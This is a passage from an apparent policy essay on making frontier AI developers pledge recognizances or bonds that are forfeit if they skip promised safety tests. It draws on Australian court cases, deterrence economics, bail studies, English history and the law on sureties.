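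The best-documented example comes from *Financial Services Licensee sentenced for failing to lodge annual financial reports* (2024), published by ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator. Odyssey Equity Finance pleaded guilty to failing to file accounts and auditor's reports for three years. In April 2024 a magistrate in Victoria discharged it without conviction on a $2,500 recognizance to be of good behaviour for twelve months, with a special condition that it file the overdue reports within that time. The maximum fine was $1,332,000 for each of the six failures, so the company pledged less than 0.2% of the maximum for one of them.

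Other corporate bonds are as small or smaller. ASIC (2022) lists ten companies that it prosecuted over missing reports in the first half of that year. Weed Australia gave a recognizance of $1,000 for twelve months, while the other nine paid fines of between $3,000 and $70,000. ASIC (2021) and ASIC (2023) record good-behaviour bonds for three more companies with late or missing reports. Courts use fines for heavier penalties. ASIC's *Three public companies fined more than a million dollars* (2026) reports that a Sydney court imposed fines totalling $1,170,000 in a single day.

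Workplace safety cases involve larger pledges, but it is unclear whether companies gave any of them. Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Court summaries* list recognizances of $1,000 to $50,000, often on top of a fine. In a construction case from July 2017, the court fined the company $200,000, and an individual gave a $50,000 pledge not to break the safety law for two years. Many entries do not identify the defendant as a company or a person. In those that label both, the company was fined and the individual gave the pledge.

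These cases establish that a company can be the principal in a recognizance and that a court can attach a specific task to the bond. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because the courts used the bonds as a lenient option for small defaults. A court setting a much larger sum would need reliable information about the company. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC 2020) found that the federal Crimes Act did not provide for independent pre-sentence reports on a company's finances and compliance culture, and recommended adding such a provision.

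The larger obstacle for AI developers is timing. A court can demand this kind of recognizance only after an offence, which is too late to secure a developer's first promise. A breach of SB 53 would not let a court demand one either, because it leads to a civil penalty, not a conviction.

### What a statute would have to contain

A bond required by statute comes closest to a recognizance, because the developer gives it in advance and owes the whole sum to the state. A legislature could make the resemblance complete by requiring the developer to acknowledge the debt before a court and file it there.

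The statute would first have to give developers a reason to sign. Rhode Island did this by withholding permission to build, and a state could forbid the release of a frontier model until the developer gives its bond. The statute should also fix the sum, or a formula for it, and state that the whole amount is a penalty due on breach, regardless of the loss. Otherwise, a court could read the bond as a promise to compensate for loss, and award nothing.

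Calling the sum a penalty creates a legal risk in the United States, because the Constitution forbids excessive fines. A developer that could no longer rely on the contract rule could still argue that $1 billion is grossly out of proportion to a missed test. The state would have a stronger reply if the sum varied with the seriousness of the breach, or if the bond covered only the most important commitments.

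The bond or the statute has to state the condition, rather than leaving it to the developer's own safety framework. The bond should also bind the developer's successors and affiliates, as the railroad's bond bound its successors. The ALRC heard a similar concern, that companies might escape a ban on government contracts by reincorporating under a new name.

Finally, the legislature has to decide who can reduce or cancel the debt. Matthews cited an old Connecticut case in which a defendant asked the court to reduce a £200 bond that secured obedience to the excise laws. The judges replied that only the legislature could do so, because it had set the sum. If lawmakers want a court to be able to reduce or cancel the debt after a trivial breach, as English magistrates can with bail sureties, they will have to write that power into the statute.

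## How large the pledge must be

Economists have studied how large a bond must be to stop police officers from taking bribes, employees from stealing and firms from polluting. A bond deters them only if they expect to lose at least as much as they would gain by breaking the promise, after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers the breach or collects the money.

### The deterrence condition

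Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test before releasing a model and is thinking of skipping it. Let G be the gain from skipping it, including the money saved on the test and the profit from releasing earlier, and let F be the penal sum in the pledge. If the state found every breach and collected every dollar, the developer would lose F by skipping the test, so the pledge would deter whenever F was at least G.

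In practice the state will miss some breaches and fail to prove others. Let p be the chance that someone finds the breach and a court declares the forfeiture. A developer that skips the test then expects to lose p × F. It may also lose less than the full sum, because a court reduces the debt or because the developer runs out of money. Let s be the share of F that it would in fact lose. The expected loss becomes p × s × F, and the pledge deters only if

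p × s × F ≥ G.

Dividing both sides by p × s gives the smallest sum that works, G ÷ (p × s). The value of p depends on who looks for breaches, and s depends largely on the developer's finances. A surety complicates the condition by adding a second party with money at risk.

As an illustration with invented figures, let G be $2 billion, p 0.3 and s 0.8. A $5 billion pledge is two and a half times the gain, but the expected loss is only 0.3 × 0.8 × $5 billion, or $1.2 billion, so the developer would expect to gain a net $800 million by skipping the test. Deterring this breach would take a pledge of about $8.3 billion. A $1 billion pledge would deter only breaches worth up to $240 million.

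A cash deposit could be smaller, about $6.7 billion, because the state already holds the money and s is 1. But the developer would have to raise that sum and leave it idle. If the money costs 10% a year more than the deposit earns in interest, the developer pays about $670 million a year, and in three years it has spent as much as the breach was worth. This cost doesn't deter a breach, because the developer pays it whether or not it runs the test.

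| Instrument | Sum due on breach | Share lost (s) | Expected loss from a breach | Yearly cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at the Californian maximum | $1 million | 1 | $300,000 | None |
| Unfunded pledge | $5 billion | 0.8 | $1.2 billion | None |
| Unfunded pledge | $8.3 billion | 0.8 | $2 billion | None |
| Cash deposit | $6.7 billion | 1 | $2 billion | About $670 million |

The case for an unfunded pledge over a deposit is that it replaces $670 million a year in real costs with an extra $1.7 billion on paper. That case weakens quickly as s falls. If s is 0.2, the pledge would have to exceed $33 billion.

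### Bonds for police officers and employees

The economic theory of such bonds goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which considered how a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) describes the choice facing an officer who earns more than he could elsewhere. If he takes a bribe and the government catches him, he loses the job and earns the lower outside wage. If nobody catches him, he profits from the bribe.

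An officer has no financial reason to take a bribe if the chance of being caught, times the extra pay he would lose, is at least the chance of escaping times the bribe. With a $1,000 bribe and a one in five chance of being caught, the job must pay at least $4,000 more than his alternative job. A short online summary, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), points out that the government can recoup the cost of these high wages by charging officers an entrance fee. The fee works as a bond, because the officer earns it back through the higher wage only if he keeps the job.

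In this calculation an officer who is caught does not profit from the bribe, whereas the developer in the example keeps its $2 billion even after paying the pledge. If the state could also take back the gain, a pledge of about $5.8 billion would be enough. But a head start is hard to take back, because the customers and investors it attracted may stay.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) applies the idea to ordinary employees. In its model, a worker posts a bond and then chooses whether to work or shirk. Shirking is worth 1 to the worker, so the bond must be at least 1 ÷ p to deter it, which is the deterrence condition with G and s both equal to 1. Because monitoring costs the employer money and a bond does not, the cheapest policy is to monitor as little as possible and demand an enormous bond. For the same reason, a government could in theory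 dismiss most of its AI inspectors, let p fall to 1%, and ask the developer to pledge $250 billion.

Real employers rely more on supervision than on large bonds. Dickens and colleagues calculated that about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, while bonds paid in advance were rare. They looked for what kept bonds small.

One possible explanation was the risk of false accusation, because workers who dislike risk would want higher pay if a mistake could cost them a large bond. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this explained much, since an employer could still use a rare but reliable check. Developers may face a greater risk, because a court could misjudge in good faith whether a complicated test met the agreed standard. If p is the chance that a court correctly finds a breach and q is the chance that it wrongly finds one by a developer that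 complied, the pledge deters only through the difference between p and q. With a q of 0.05, the pledge needed in the example rises from $8.3 billion to $10 billion, and a developer that keeps its promise still has an expected loss of $500 million.

Dickens and colleagues also rejected the simplest explanation for why bonds are rare, that workers lack the cash. Employers could still take whatever cash new workers had as a bond, yet they seldom take any. A more serious problem is that an employer holding a bond can profit by falsely accusing an honest worker of shirking. Paying forfeited bonds to a charity such as the Red Cross does not solve this, because the employer can still threaten a forfeiture to make the worker accept lower pay or worse conditions. Dickens and colleagues thought this risk limited bonds but was not usually decisive. They found it most plausible that bonds are rare because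 the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and because harsh punishments damage morale.

### From workers to polluters

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, applied this analysis to pollution. A firm would post an environmental bond in advance and forfeit it if its activities caused harm. Economists had recently promoted such bonds for innovative activities with uncertain effects, a description that also fits frontier AI. Shogren and colleagues examined moral hazard, cash shortages and legal restrictions as limits on these bonds. In the later *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*, Govindasamy attributed the moral hazard to the government and concluded that cash shortages made bonds much less attractive in farming. He added that a bond requires the regulator to monitor each firm individually.

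All three limits affect an AI pledge, though unequally. A state that could collect $8.3 billion would have a motive to find a breach. Its officials could also threaten a forfeiture to get something unrelated to safety, such as a better price on a government contract, much as the employer could with the worker's bond. Requiring an independent court to declare the forfeiture reduces both dangers. Setting the penalty by statute resolves most of the legal difficulty, as *Clark v. Barnard* established for Rhode Island's railroad bond. An unfunded pledge avoids the cash shortage at the outset, but leaves open whether the developer could pay after a forfeiture.

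### Debtors who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care and engage too readily in risky activities. Someone with $30,000 who may become liable for $100,000 will act as if the liability were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

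Society does best when the cost of precautions plus the expected harm is as low as possible. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident it causes instead minimises the cost of precautions plus the probability of an accident multiplied by its assets. Because its assets are smaller than the harm, each precaution saves the company less than it saves society. If its assets are small enough, it takes no precautions.

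For a pledge, this means s can fall as F rises. If the developer in the example could pay at most $4 billion, s is 0.8 for a $5 billion pledge. If the legislature raises the pledge to $8.3 billion, s drops to 0.48 and the expected loss is still $1.2 billion. A larger pledge helps only if s is below 1 for some other reason, such as courts routinely reducing forfeitures by a fifth. When the developer's assets are the limit, the state has to find more breaches. With $4 billion to lose, the developer would run the test only if p were at least 0.5.

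Shavell also compared a rule that makes injurers pay for every accident with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they took less care than the law required. The negligence rule works better on people with limited assets because proper care removes their liability entirely, whereas under the stricter rule it only makes liability less likely. Even someone who could not pay for the whole harm may therefore take full care under the negligence rule.

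A pledge has the same advantage, because a developer that keeps its promise owes nothing. It can also apply before any accident. If skipping the $2 billion test adds three percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, it adds $3 billion in expected harm, so the developer ought to run the test. A developer that has $20 billion and faces only damages will skip it, because skipping adds just $600 million to its expected loss. With the $8.3 billion pledge and an s of 0.8, it would have to pay about $6.7 billion after a proven breach, which it can afford, so it has a reason to run the test. A pledge the developer can afford can therefore secure a precaution against a harm that no company could pay for. It does not correct the other mistake Shavell describes, since a developer that runs every promised test may still build a model that is too dangerous to be worth building.

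One remedy is to admit only companies that could pay. Shavell objected that such a rule shuts out some operators who should be in business. His example was a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but whose expected losses were about $100,000. An operator willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant should be allowed to, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might exclude him. Shavell (2005) returned to this trade-off. A uniform $8.3 billion requirement for AI developers would likewise exclude careful small companies, including some whose gain from skipping a test is far below $2 billion. Setting F according to each developer's likely gain would exclude fewer of them.

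### Pledges between rivals

Some of a developer's gain comes from overtaking competitors, so the right sum for its pledge depends on what they do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this competition with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. It compares sanctions on all unsafe development with sanctions only on teams that had promised to be safe.

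In the model, two teams race through about 100 rounds of development towards a prize of 10,000 points. A team that follows safety precautions loses 1 point a round. A team that ignores them keeps that point and, in the main example, moves one and a half times as fast. The teams also share 4 points each round in proportion to their speed. The fastest team takes the prize, and teams that finish together split it. An unsafe team may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

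The best policy depends on how likely that disaster is. At this speed, the teams do better overall by racing if the risk is below about 33%. Above about 78%, they choose safety without any sanctions. Between those levels, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but each has an incentive to cut corners. At a 50% risk, for instance, each team averages 51 points a round if both are safe and 38.5 if both are unsafe.

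Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to be safe, with the promise taking effect only if both agree. If a team breaks its promise, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes may also slow itself down. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. In a simulated population of 100, teams could promise and keep their word, promise and cheat, or decline to promise and then act safely or unsafely. When rivals did the punishing, another type of team promised, kept its word and punished cheats, but raced unsafely against anyone who refused to promise.

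Promises did better than blanket sanctions in two situations. When risk was low and sanctions were strong and cheap to impose, blanket sanctions suppressed racing that benefited the teams, while the promise system let teams race openly by declining to promise. When risk was in the middle range and sanctions were costly to impose, promises reduced unsafe behaviour that blanket sanctions left in place, because a team that refused to promise faced an unsafe rival instead of a safe one it could overtake. At high risk, teams were safe under either system. Weak sanctions, however, let teams that promised and then cheated survive.

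The result supports voluntary pledges with real penalties, but it rests on assumptions that favour them. Cheating is always detected in the model, so p is effectively 1. The sanction also slows a team directly, which reduces its chance of the prize however little money it has, whereas a forfeited pledge slows a developer only if it must then cut spending on research or computing. Han and colleagues judge the collective good by the teams' own payoffs, and a disaster in their model harms nobody outside the race. Their case for leaving low-risk racing alone therefore does not carry over to AI systems that could kill bystanders.

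Their figures also suggest that a developer's pledge could be smaller if its rivals were bound too. At a 50% risk, a team gains about 25 points a round by switching from safe to unsafe against a safe rival, and about 38 against an unsafe one, so the penalty would have to be about one and a half times as large when the rival is unsafe. A legislature could therefore require pledges from all the leading developers at once, or let each pledge take effect only when the others do. The required sum would stay high if the legislature could not bind a rival.

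### Where the formula stops working

The deterrence condition includes the developer's gain but not the harm to others. The legislature therefore need not estimate that harm, but underestimating the gain is dangerous. Suppose skipping a test adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected harm of $100 billion. An $8.3 billion pledge deters the breach if the gain is $2 billion. If the gain is $3 billion, the developer skips the test, and the state recovers at most about $6.7 billion, a fifteenth of the expected harm. A legislature that is unsure of the gain should therefore set the pledge well above what its best estimate of the gain implies. If a catastrophe reveals the breach, the victims' claims will compete with the state's for the same assets, so s will be lowest in the most harmful cases.

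Gains from winning a race are especially hard to estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes an existential race for market share among frontier developers and lists first-mover advantages among the forces that can distort a firm's attention to safety. If winning were worth $500 billion and skipping a test raised a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, G would be $25 billion and the pledge would have to be about $104 billion. A pledge is even less of a deterrent to a developer that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second, because it would either pay out of its winnings or pay almost nothing.

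The developer also acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in the young AI industry. If a founder believes the chance of being caught is 10% when it is 30%, the $8.3 billion pledge will not deter him, and the state would need a pledge of $25 billion.

The condition also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose an executive who owns 0.1% of the developer decides whether to run the test. With the $8.3 billion pledge, her share of the expected loss is $2 million, equal to her share of the $2 billion gain. If an early release also earns her a $10 million bonus, she gains a net $10 million by skipping the test. Deterring her through the company's money alone would take a pledge of $50 billion.

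Putting the executive's own money at risk would be cheaper. But if she only had to repay the bonus after a forfeiture, her expected repayment would be $3 million, and she would still profit from skipping the test. Deterring her would require putting more than the bonus at risk. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people when the threat of losing their assets would not, although criminal punishment is costly for society.

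## Evidence from courts on pledges without cash

Bail lets us test whether the deterrence condition holds when nobody pays in advance. Courts release some accused people on a bare promise to return, some on an unfunded pledge, some on a deposit and some on a bail company's bond. Researchers have compared how often each group misses a hearing. In the best-known study, the bail companies' clients missed hearings least often, but later work has found little or no benefit from having money at stake.

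### Bail companies and bare promises

*The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) used US Justice Department records on about 36,000 felony defendants whom courts released between 1988 and 1996. The records came from around 40 jurisdictions, chosen to represent the 75 most populous counties. Of the defendants released on their own recognizance, which here means only a promise to appear, 26% missed at least one hearing, compared with 17% of bail companies' clients.

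The two groups differed from the start because judges decide who has to pay. Helland and Tabarrok therefore estimated each defendant's chance of getting each form of release, based on the charge, criminal record, age, sex, county and similar facts. They compared people with almost the same chances who got different forms of release. If judges relied on nothing else that affects attendance, the remaining gap is the effect of the form of release.

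After this matching, bail companies' clients were 7.3 percentage points less likely to miss a hearing than people released on a bare promise, and 3.9 points less likely than people on deposit bonds. They were about as likely to miss one as people who had paid their full bail in cash.

The deposit bonds are the closest thing in this study to an unfunded pledge. The defendant gave the court 10% of the bail or less and owed the rest on default. The median bond was $5,000, so a typical defendant paid no more than $500 and pledged at least $4,500 that nobody had set aside. Helland and Tabarrok also put fully unsecured bonds in this group. Defendants in the group were about three percentage points less likely to miss a hearing than similar defendants released on a bare promise. On these figures, the defendant's own debt explains less than half of the bail companies' advantage. Much of the rest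 probably came from what the companies did, such as reminding clients of court dates and getting relatives to co-sign, which meant that a defendant's mother might lose her house if he fled.

The gap was wider among defendants who missed a hearing. A year later, 32% of those released on a bare promise were still at large, compared with 21% of bail companies' clients. Matching similar defendants widened the gap to 17 percentage points. Deposit bonds did no better than bare promises here. People who had paid their whole bail in cash were the most likely to still be at large, at 40%. Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is that someone with a lot of cash at stake skips court only if he intends to disappear.

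Bail companies had a motive and the means to find their clients. A court typically gave them 90 to 180 days to bring a client back before they had to pay, and the law let them make the arrest themselves. The police had other priorities, and California alone had more than 2.5 million unserved arrest warrants in December 1998.

The main weakness of the study is that matching cannot account for what a judge or bail company knew but nobody recorded. Helland and Tabarrok checked for this in several ways. They reasoned that people who are likely to flee are also likely to be arrested for something new, and found that matched clients of bail companies were rearrested about as often as people released on a bare promise. They also looked at defendants who were released on a bare promise and then arrested for another crime. Of those bonded by a bail company after the second arrest, about 1.5% became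 fugitives in the *first* case, compared with 8% of those released on a bare promise again. Neither group had money at stake in the first case, so the companies' supervision and pursuit are a plausible cause. But the groups were small (134 and 191 people), and the companies had chosen their clients.

### Unfunded debts in Colorado

In *Unsecured Bonds*, Jones (2013) compared defendants who had all pledged money. Colorado law at the time required every bail bond to state a sum, but a judge could let the defendant leave jail without paying any of it. Jones followed people booked into ten county jails in 2008 and 2009. Courts released 1,309 of them before their cases ended, 404 on unsecured bonds and 905 on secured ones, nearly all of the latter from bail companies. Only the defendant had signed 85% of the unsecured bonds, so in those cases the defendant's own debt was the only money at stake.

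Jones sorted the defendants into four groups with a risk score and compared the two kinds of bond within each group.

| Risk group | Attended every hearing, unsecured bond | Attended every hearing, secured bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 97% of 137 | 93% of 128 |
| 2 | 87% of 208 | 85% of 434 |
| 3 | 80% of 45 | 78% of 250 |
| 4 (highest) | 43% of 14 | 53% of 93 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But 94% of defendants with unsecured bonds got out of jail before their case ended, compared with 61% of those with secured bonds.

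Jones's data don't fully support his conclusion that unsecured bonds are as effective as secured ones. In the second risk group, the largest, a rough 95% confidence interval ranges from secured bonds performing about three points better than unsecured ones to eight points worse. That excludes a large benefit from secured bonds but not a modest one. The fourth group, which contains the defendants a court would worry about most, has only 14 people with unsecured bonds.

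His result on fugitives is even weaker. Among defendants who had missed a hearing, 10% of those with unsecured bonds (five of 48) and 9% of those with secured bonds were still at large when data collection ended. With so few cases, Jones could not have detected the effect even if bail companies had halved the rate, so his study does not refute Helland and Tabarrok on recapture.

Selection could also have affected the comparison in either direction. Judges may have demanded secured bonds from people who seemed unreliable in ways the risk score did not reflect. But about two in five defendants with secured bonds never got out, and those who did may have had more money or more helpful families.

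### Courts that stopped asking for money

A policy change is a better test because it alters the terms of release for reasons unrelated to the individual defendant. On 21 February 2018, Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his prosecutors would no longer ask for cash bail when the main charge was one of 25 less serious offences. Magistrates could still impose it. In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, Ouss and Stevenson (2022) used 22,589 cases to compare those the policy covered with those it did not, before and after the announcement.

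Release on a bare promise rose by 11 percentage points in the covered cases, relative to the others. Small secured bail and supervised release each fell by about four points, and unsecured bail fell by a little over two. The proportion of defendants in jail hardly changed, so the policy mostly removed debts and supervision from people who would have been free anyway. The debts were not trivial for the defendants, three-quarters of whom were poor enough to get a public defender. Before the policy, small secured bail averaged $3,750 and unsecured bail $4,900.

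Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable rise in missed hearings or new charges, but how large an effect this rules out depends on the method. Only about one defendant in nine got different terms because of the policy, so even a substantial effect on those defendants would barely change the average. In the simplest calculation, a bare promise could have raised their rate of missed hearings by up to 8.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between bail companies and bare promises in Helland and Tabarrok's study. A second calculation, which uses the fact that one magistrate responded differently from the rest, lowers the maximum to 3.8 points. When Ouss and Stevenson looked only at offences where cash bail fell but supervision did not, the maximum was one or two points.

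Ouss and Stevenson suggest several reasons why the money made so little difference. Some people attend because a court told them to. Others already fear arrest, since missing court is a crime, or doubt that the city would collect the debt. Many people miss court by accident, and a larger debt wouldn't help someone who has forgotten the date. Ouss and Stevenson cite an experiment in which clearer court forms reduced missed hearings by 13% and text-message reminders reduced them by 21%.

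In 2017, judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began moving felony defendants from bonds with a 10% deposit to bonds with no deposit. This is almost exactly the choice between a funded and an unfunded pledge. No bail companies were involved, because Illinois had banned commercial bail long before. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*, 3,559 more defendants received no-deposit bonds than would have otherwise, and the share of released defendants who missed a hearing rose from 17% to 20%. Courts also released about 500 more people, but this could explain the whole rise only if most of them missed a hearing. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the figures suggest that removing the deposit increased missed hearings only slightly.

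Illinois abolished money bail, including unfunded pledges, in September 2023. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago evaluated the first year, and Hancock's *A year after end of cash bail* (2024) reported that they had found no change in the rate of missed hearings. The Daily Herald's *What's happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* described a decline, with important caveats. Neither account suggests that people missed more hearings once they had no money to lose. But comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of ending money bail from the effects of other changes, including which defendants the courts released.

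### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when each study is read as a comparison between two particular forms of release.

| Place and period | More at stake | Less at stake | Effect on missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US counties, 1988–96 | Bail company's bond | Bare promise | 7.3 points lower with the bond |
| Large US counties, 1988–96 | Deposit of 10% or less, or unsecured bond | Bare promise | About 3 points lower with the bond |
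| Colorado, 2008–10 | Secured bond, usually from a bail company | Unfunded pledge | No clear difference |
| Philadelphia, 2017–18 | Small bail, unfunded pledge or supervision | Bare promise | No detectable difference |
| Cook County, after 2017 | 10% deposit | Unfunded pledge | 3 points higher after the change |
| Illinois, 2023–24 | Money bail | No money bail | No rise in the first year |

In Colorado, both groups owed money if they missed court, so Jones could test whether taking cash or a bail company's guarantee in advance helps, but not whether the debt itself does. The Philadelphia evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of the debt, although mostly for minor charges. Helland and Tabarrok studied defendants who faced felony charges and had more reason to flee. The largest effect they found was on recapture, where bail companies pursued defendants whom the police often did not.

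From the evidence, I think an unfunded debt reduces missed hearings by between zero and three percentage points, and that also taking a deposit reduces them by a further, similarly small amount.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a larger debt improves attendance. Jones found no significant link between the amount of a secured bond and attendance, but judges may set higher sums for people they expect to flee, which would hide a benefit. Helland and Tabarrok cite several economic studies from the 1970s and early 1980s, which generally found that higher bail reduced missed hearings.

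### Collecting forfeited bail

An unfunded pledge deters only people who expect the state to collect. Ontario has tried to strengthen collection and, more recently, to replace the pledge with cash. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Tightening Bail Requirements to Protect Communities* proposed deposits that the province could take automatically after a forfeiture, to "help make bail real and consequential". It also proposed requiring sureties to keep their details up to date and strengthening powers to garnish wages and to seize and sell property. Ontario would have had little need for these measures if it could already collect easily.

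From 17 August 2026, the deposit rule required anyone released on a promise to pay, or their surety, to deposit the full sum within two business days. The Canadian Press's *Ontario's new cash bail system on hold after judge grants injunction* (2026) explains that they previously paid only if the accused broke the conditions and a court ordered payment. Two civil liberties and defence lawyers' groups challenged the rule. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Factum of the Applicants/Moving Parties* (2026) points out that, under the federal Criminal Code, judges are to prefer a promise to pay when the accused or the surety has "reasonably recoverable assets".

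Ontario replied that the deposit was due only after release and that failing to pay it could lead to a fine of up to $5,000 but not to jail. The challengers answered that people who could not find the cash, or a surety willing to deposit it, would stay in custody. On 31 August, in *Corporation of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association et al. v. Ontario* (Chalmers, 2026), the court suspended the rule until it could decide whether the rule was constitutional. The dispute concerns personal liberty and the division of powers between Ontario and the federal government, so it would not prevent a legislature from demanding cash from a company.

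American figures show that courts can fail to collect even from professional sureties. The Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, argues in *All profit, no risk* that bail companies and their insurers almost always avoid paying when a client disappears. Sawyer, who compiled figures for the group, lists $1.1 million in unpaid forfeitures in 2016–17 for Los Angeles County, where over 99% of bonds came from commercial sureties. For Crittenden County, Arkansas, she lists more than $2.1 million in uncollected forfeitures in the mid-1990s.

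These sums cannot be turned into collection rates without the total that courts declared forfeit over the same periods, so they cannot provide a value for s, the share of the pledge that a developer would actually lose. They do show that a solvent guarantor is not enough if the court does not pursue the debt. They also complicate Helland and Tabarrok's account, since a bail company that expects to avoid paying has less reason to chase its clients.

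### Pledges to keep the peace

A developer's safety commitments are closer to promises of good behaviour than to bail, which secures a promise to appear in court. The longest record of pledges for good behaviour comes from English justices of the peace. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, they took recognizances from many people whose neighbours feared violence from them. The person bound commonly pledged tens of pounds, and two sureties pledged smaller amounts. Many of these pledges lasted only until the next sitting of the county court, which normally released the person if nobody complained again.

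Surviving court records contain many such pledges and comparatively few forfeitures. The threat of forfeiture may have worked, but the neighbours may also have settled their quarrel, or nobody may have wanted the trouble of proving a breach. Since a forfeiture depended on someone's complaint, the records cannot show whether people kept their pledges or broke them without anyone complaining. A low number of forfeitures under an AI pledge would be just as hard to interpret unless someone independent had been checking for breaches.

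### Henry VII and his nobles

The nearest historical case of powerful people bound by large unfunded debts is the reign of Henry VII of England (1485–1509). Henry had won the crown in battle and distrusted many of his nobles. He made them acknowledge debts to him that became payable if they were disloyal or broke other conditions, and he often required their friends and relatives to stand as sureties. The historian J. R. Lander found that 36 of the 62 noble families he counted had given such bonds or recognizances, many of them more than once. Individual pledges could run to thousands of pounds, when many nobles had incomes of about a thousand pounds a year or less.

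Henry did not need to collect the full sums to benefit from them. In 1507 a court fined George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, about £70,000 for keeping an illegal private retinue. Hardly anyone in England could have paid that, and the king settled for £5,000 in instalments. The rest of the debt gave Henry a hold over Bergavenny. The king's lawyers, especially Richard Empson and Edmund Dudley, pursued debts and old offences through a small committee of the royal council, which sat without a jury.

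The nobles who had given these pledges mostly stayed obedient, and Henry died a natural death. But it is hard to credit the pledges alone, because he could also imprison nobles, confiscate their estates or execute them. The system did not outlast him. Within days of his death, his son, Henry VIII, had Empson and Dudley arrested, and both were beheaded in 1510. In prison, Dudley listed people he thought the old king had treated too harshly. Henry VIII cancelled many of the recognizances, some on the stated ground that they had been unjust.

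Officials who could enforce an AI pledge at their own discretion would have the same kind of hold over a developer. Discretion also weakens deterrence, because a later government could choose to cancel the debt. A developer might skip a test in the hope that a friendlier administration would do so. A clear condition and a decision by an independent court would reduce both problems.

### From defendants to developers

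The bail studies apply only partly to companies, because a defendant who misses court faces a warrant, possible arrest and a new criminal charge, whatever he has pledged. These threats may explain why adding or removing a few thousand dollars made so little difference in Philadelphia. A developer that breaks its safety framework in California faces only a civil fine, so the money it pledged would matter more. The weak effect of small bail debts is therefore not strong evidence that a large corporate debt would fail. The good attendance of people with unfunded pledges in Colorado also does not show that a pledge would succeed without the threat of arrest.

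Companies are also less likely than defendants to breach by accident. A large developer has lawyers and compliance staff, so skipping a major test before a release would usually be a deliberate decision. The deterrence condition describes such a decision better than it describes a defendant who forgot his court date. But the person making the decision may care more about a bonus than about the company's debt, whereas a defendant owes the money himself.

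The bail studies provide almost no evidence about conduct between hearings. Colorado courts could not make defendants forfeit bail for committing a new crime, so we would expect both groups to offend at similar rates, as Jones found, even if debts deter strongly. In Philadelphia, too, the debt fell due when a defendant missed court. The studies therefore bear on a developer's promise to deliver a test report by a certain date, but not on a promise to run its whole safety programme well.

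Bail companies had their largest measured effect in recapturing fugitives, which has little equivalent in AI. A recaptured fugitive can still be tried, but if a developer releases an untested model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it, no surety can retrieve every copy. A surety for an AI developer would therefore have to act before the breach to be useful.

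## What the third-party surety adds

A surety can strengthen a developer's pledge in three ways. It can make the state more certain of getting its money, it can refuse to back a developer it does not trust, and it can watch the developer afterwards and stop it from breaking its promise. Guaranteed payment is the easiest of these to arrange, but on its own it gives the developer no extra reason to keep its word.

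### Payment, selection and supervision

The developer in the earlier example gains $2 billion by skipping a test, faces a 30% chance of forfeiture and has pledged $8.3 billion, but could pay only $4 billion. Without a surety, a forfeiture would leave the state $4.3 billion short. A solvent surety would pay the difference. The developer would still lose only $4 billion, because the surety cannot recover more from it than it has. Its expected loss is $1.2 billion with or without the surety, so it still skips the test.

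The third-party surety would bear the missing $4.3 billion, so a breach would cost it about $1.3 billion on average. This gives it a reason to turn the developer away or to spend money making sure the test takes place.

A surety's refusal to back a developer matters only if the law forbids a release without a surety. Even then, a surety with a right to repayment mainly wants to know whether the developer could repay it, so it may prefer a rich but careless developer to a careful start-up. Charging careless developers a higher fee would encourage them to improve before they apply. But once a developer has paid, the money is gone whether or not it runs the test, so the fee affects that choice only through the prospect of a higher one at renewal.

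A surety's supervision could influence the decision itself, but only if the surety has its own money at risk, can find out what the developer is doing and has some means of stopping it.

### Whether the developer should repay its surety

Commercial suretyship allows a surety to be repaid for its loss, but English criminal law forbids agreements to repay a bail surety. Under section 9 of the Bail Act 1976, *Offence of agreeing to indemnify sureties in criminal proceedings*, both parties to such an agreement are guilty, whether repayment is in money or in kind. The offence applies whether they agree before or after the surety signs, and even if the person never becomes a surety. The maximum sentence is twelve months in prison, and prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. New South Wales has a similar offence, but its text on AustLII makes an exception for a minister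 who covers the losses of government staff standing surety for children in care.

The English courts had refused to enforce such agreements long before the 1976 act. *The Law Of Contracts*, Williston's American treatise, explains that the surety is meant to remain personally responsible, and that a surety whom the accused will repay has no motive to be vigilant. The courts would not even help the accused recover money he had given the surety as security.

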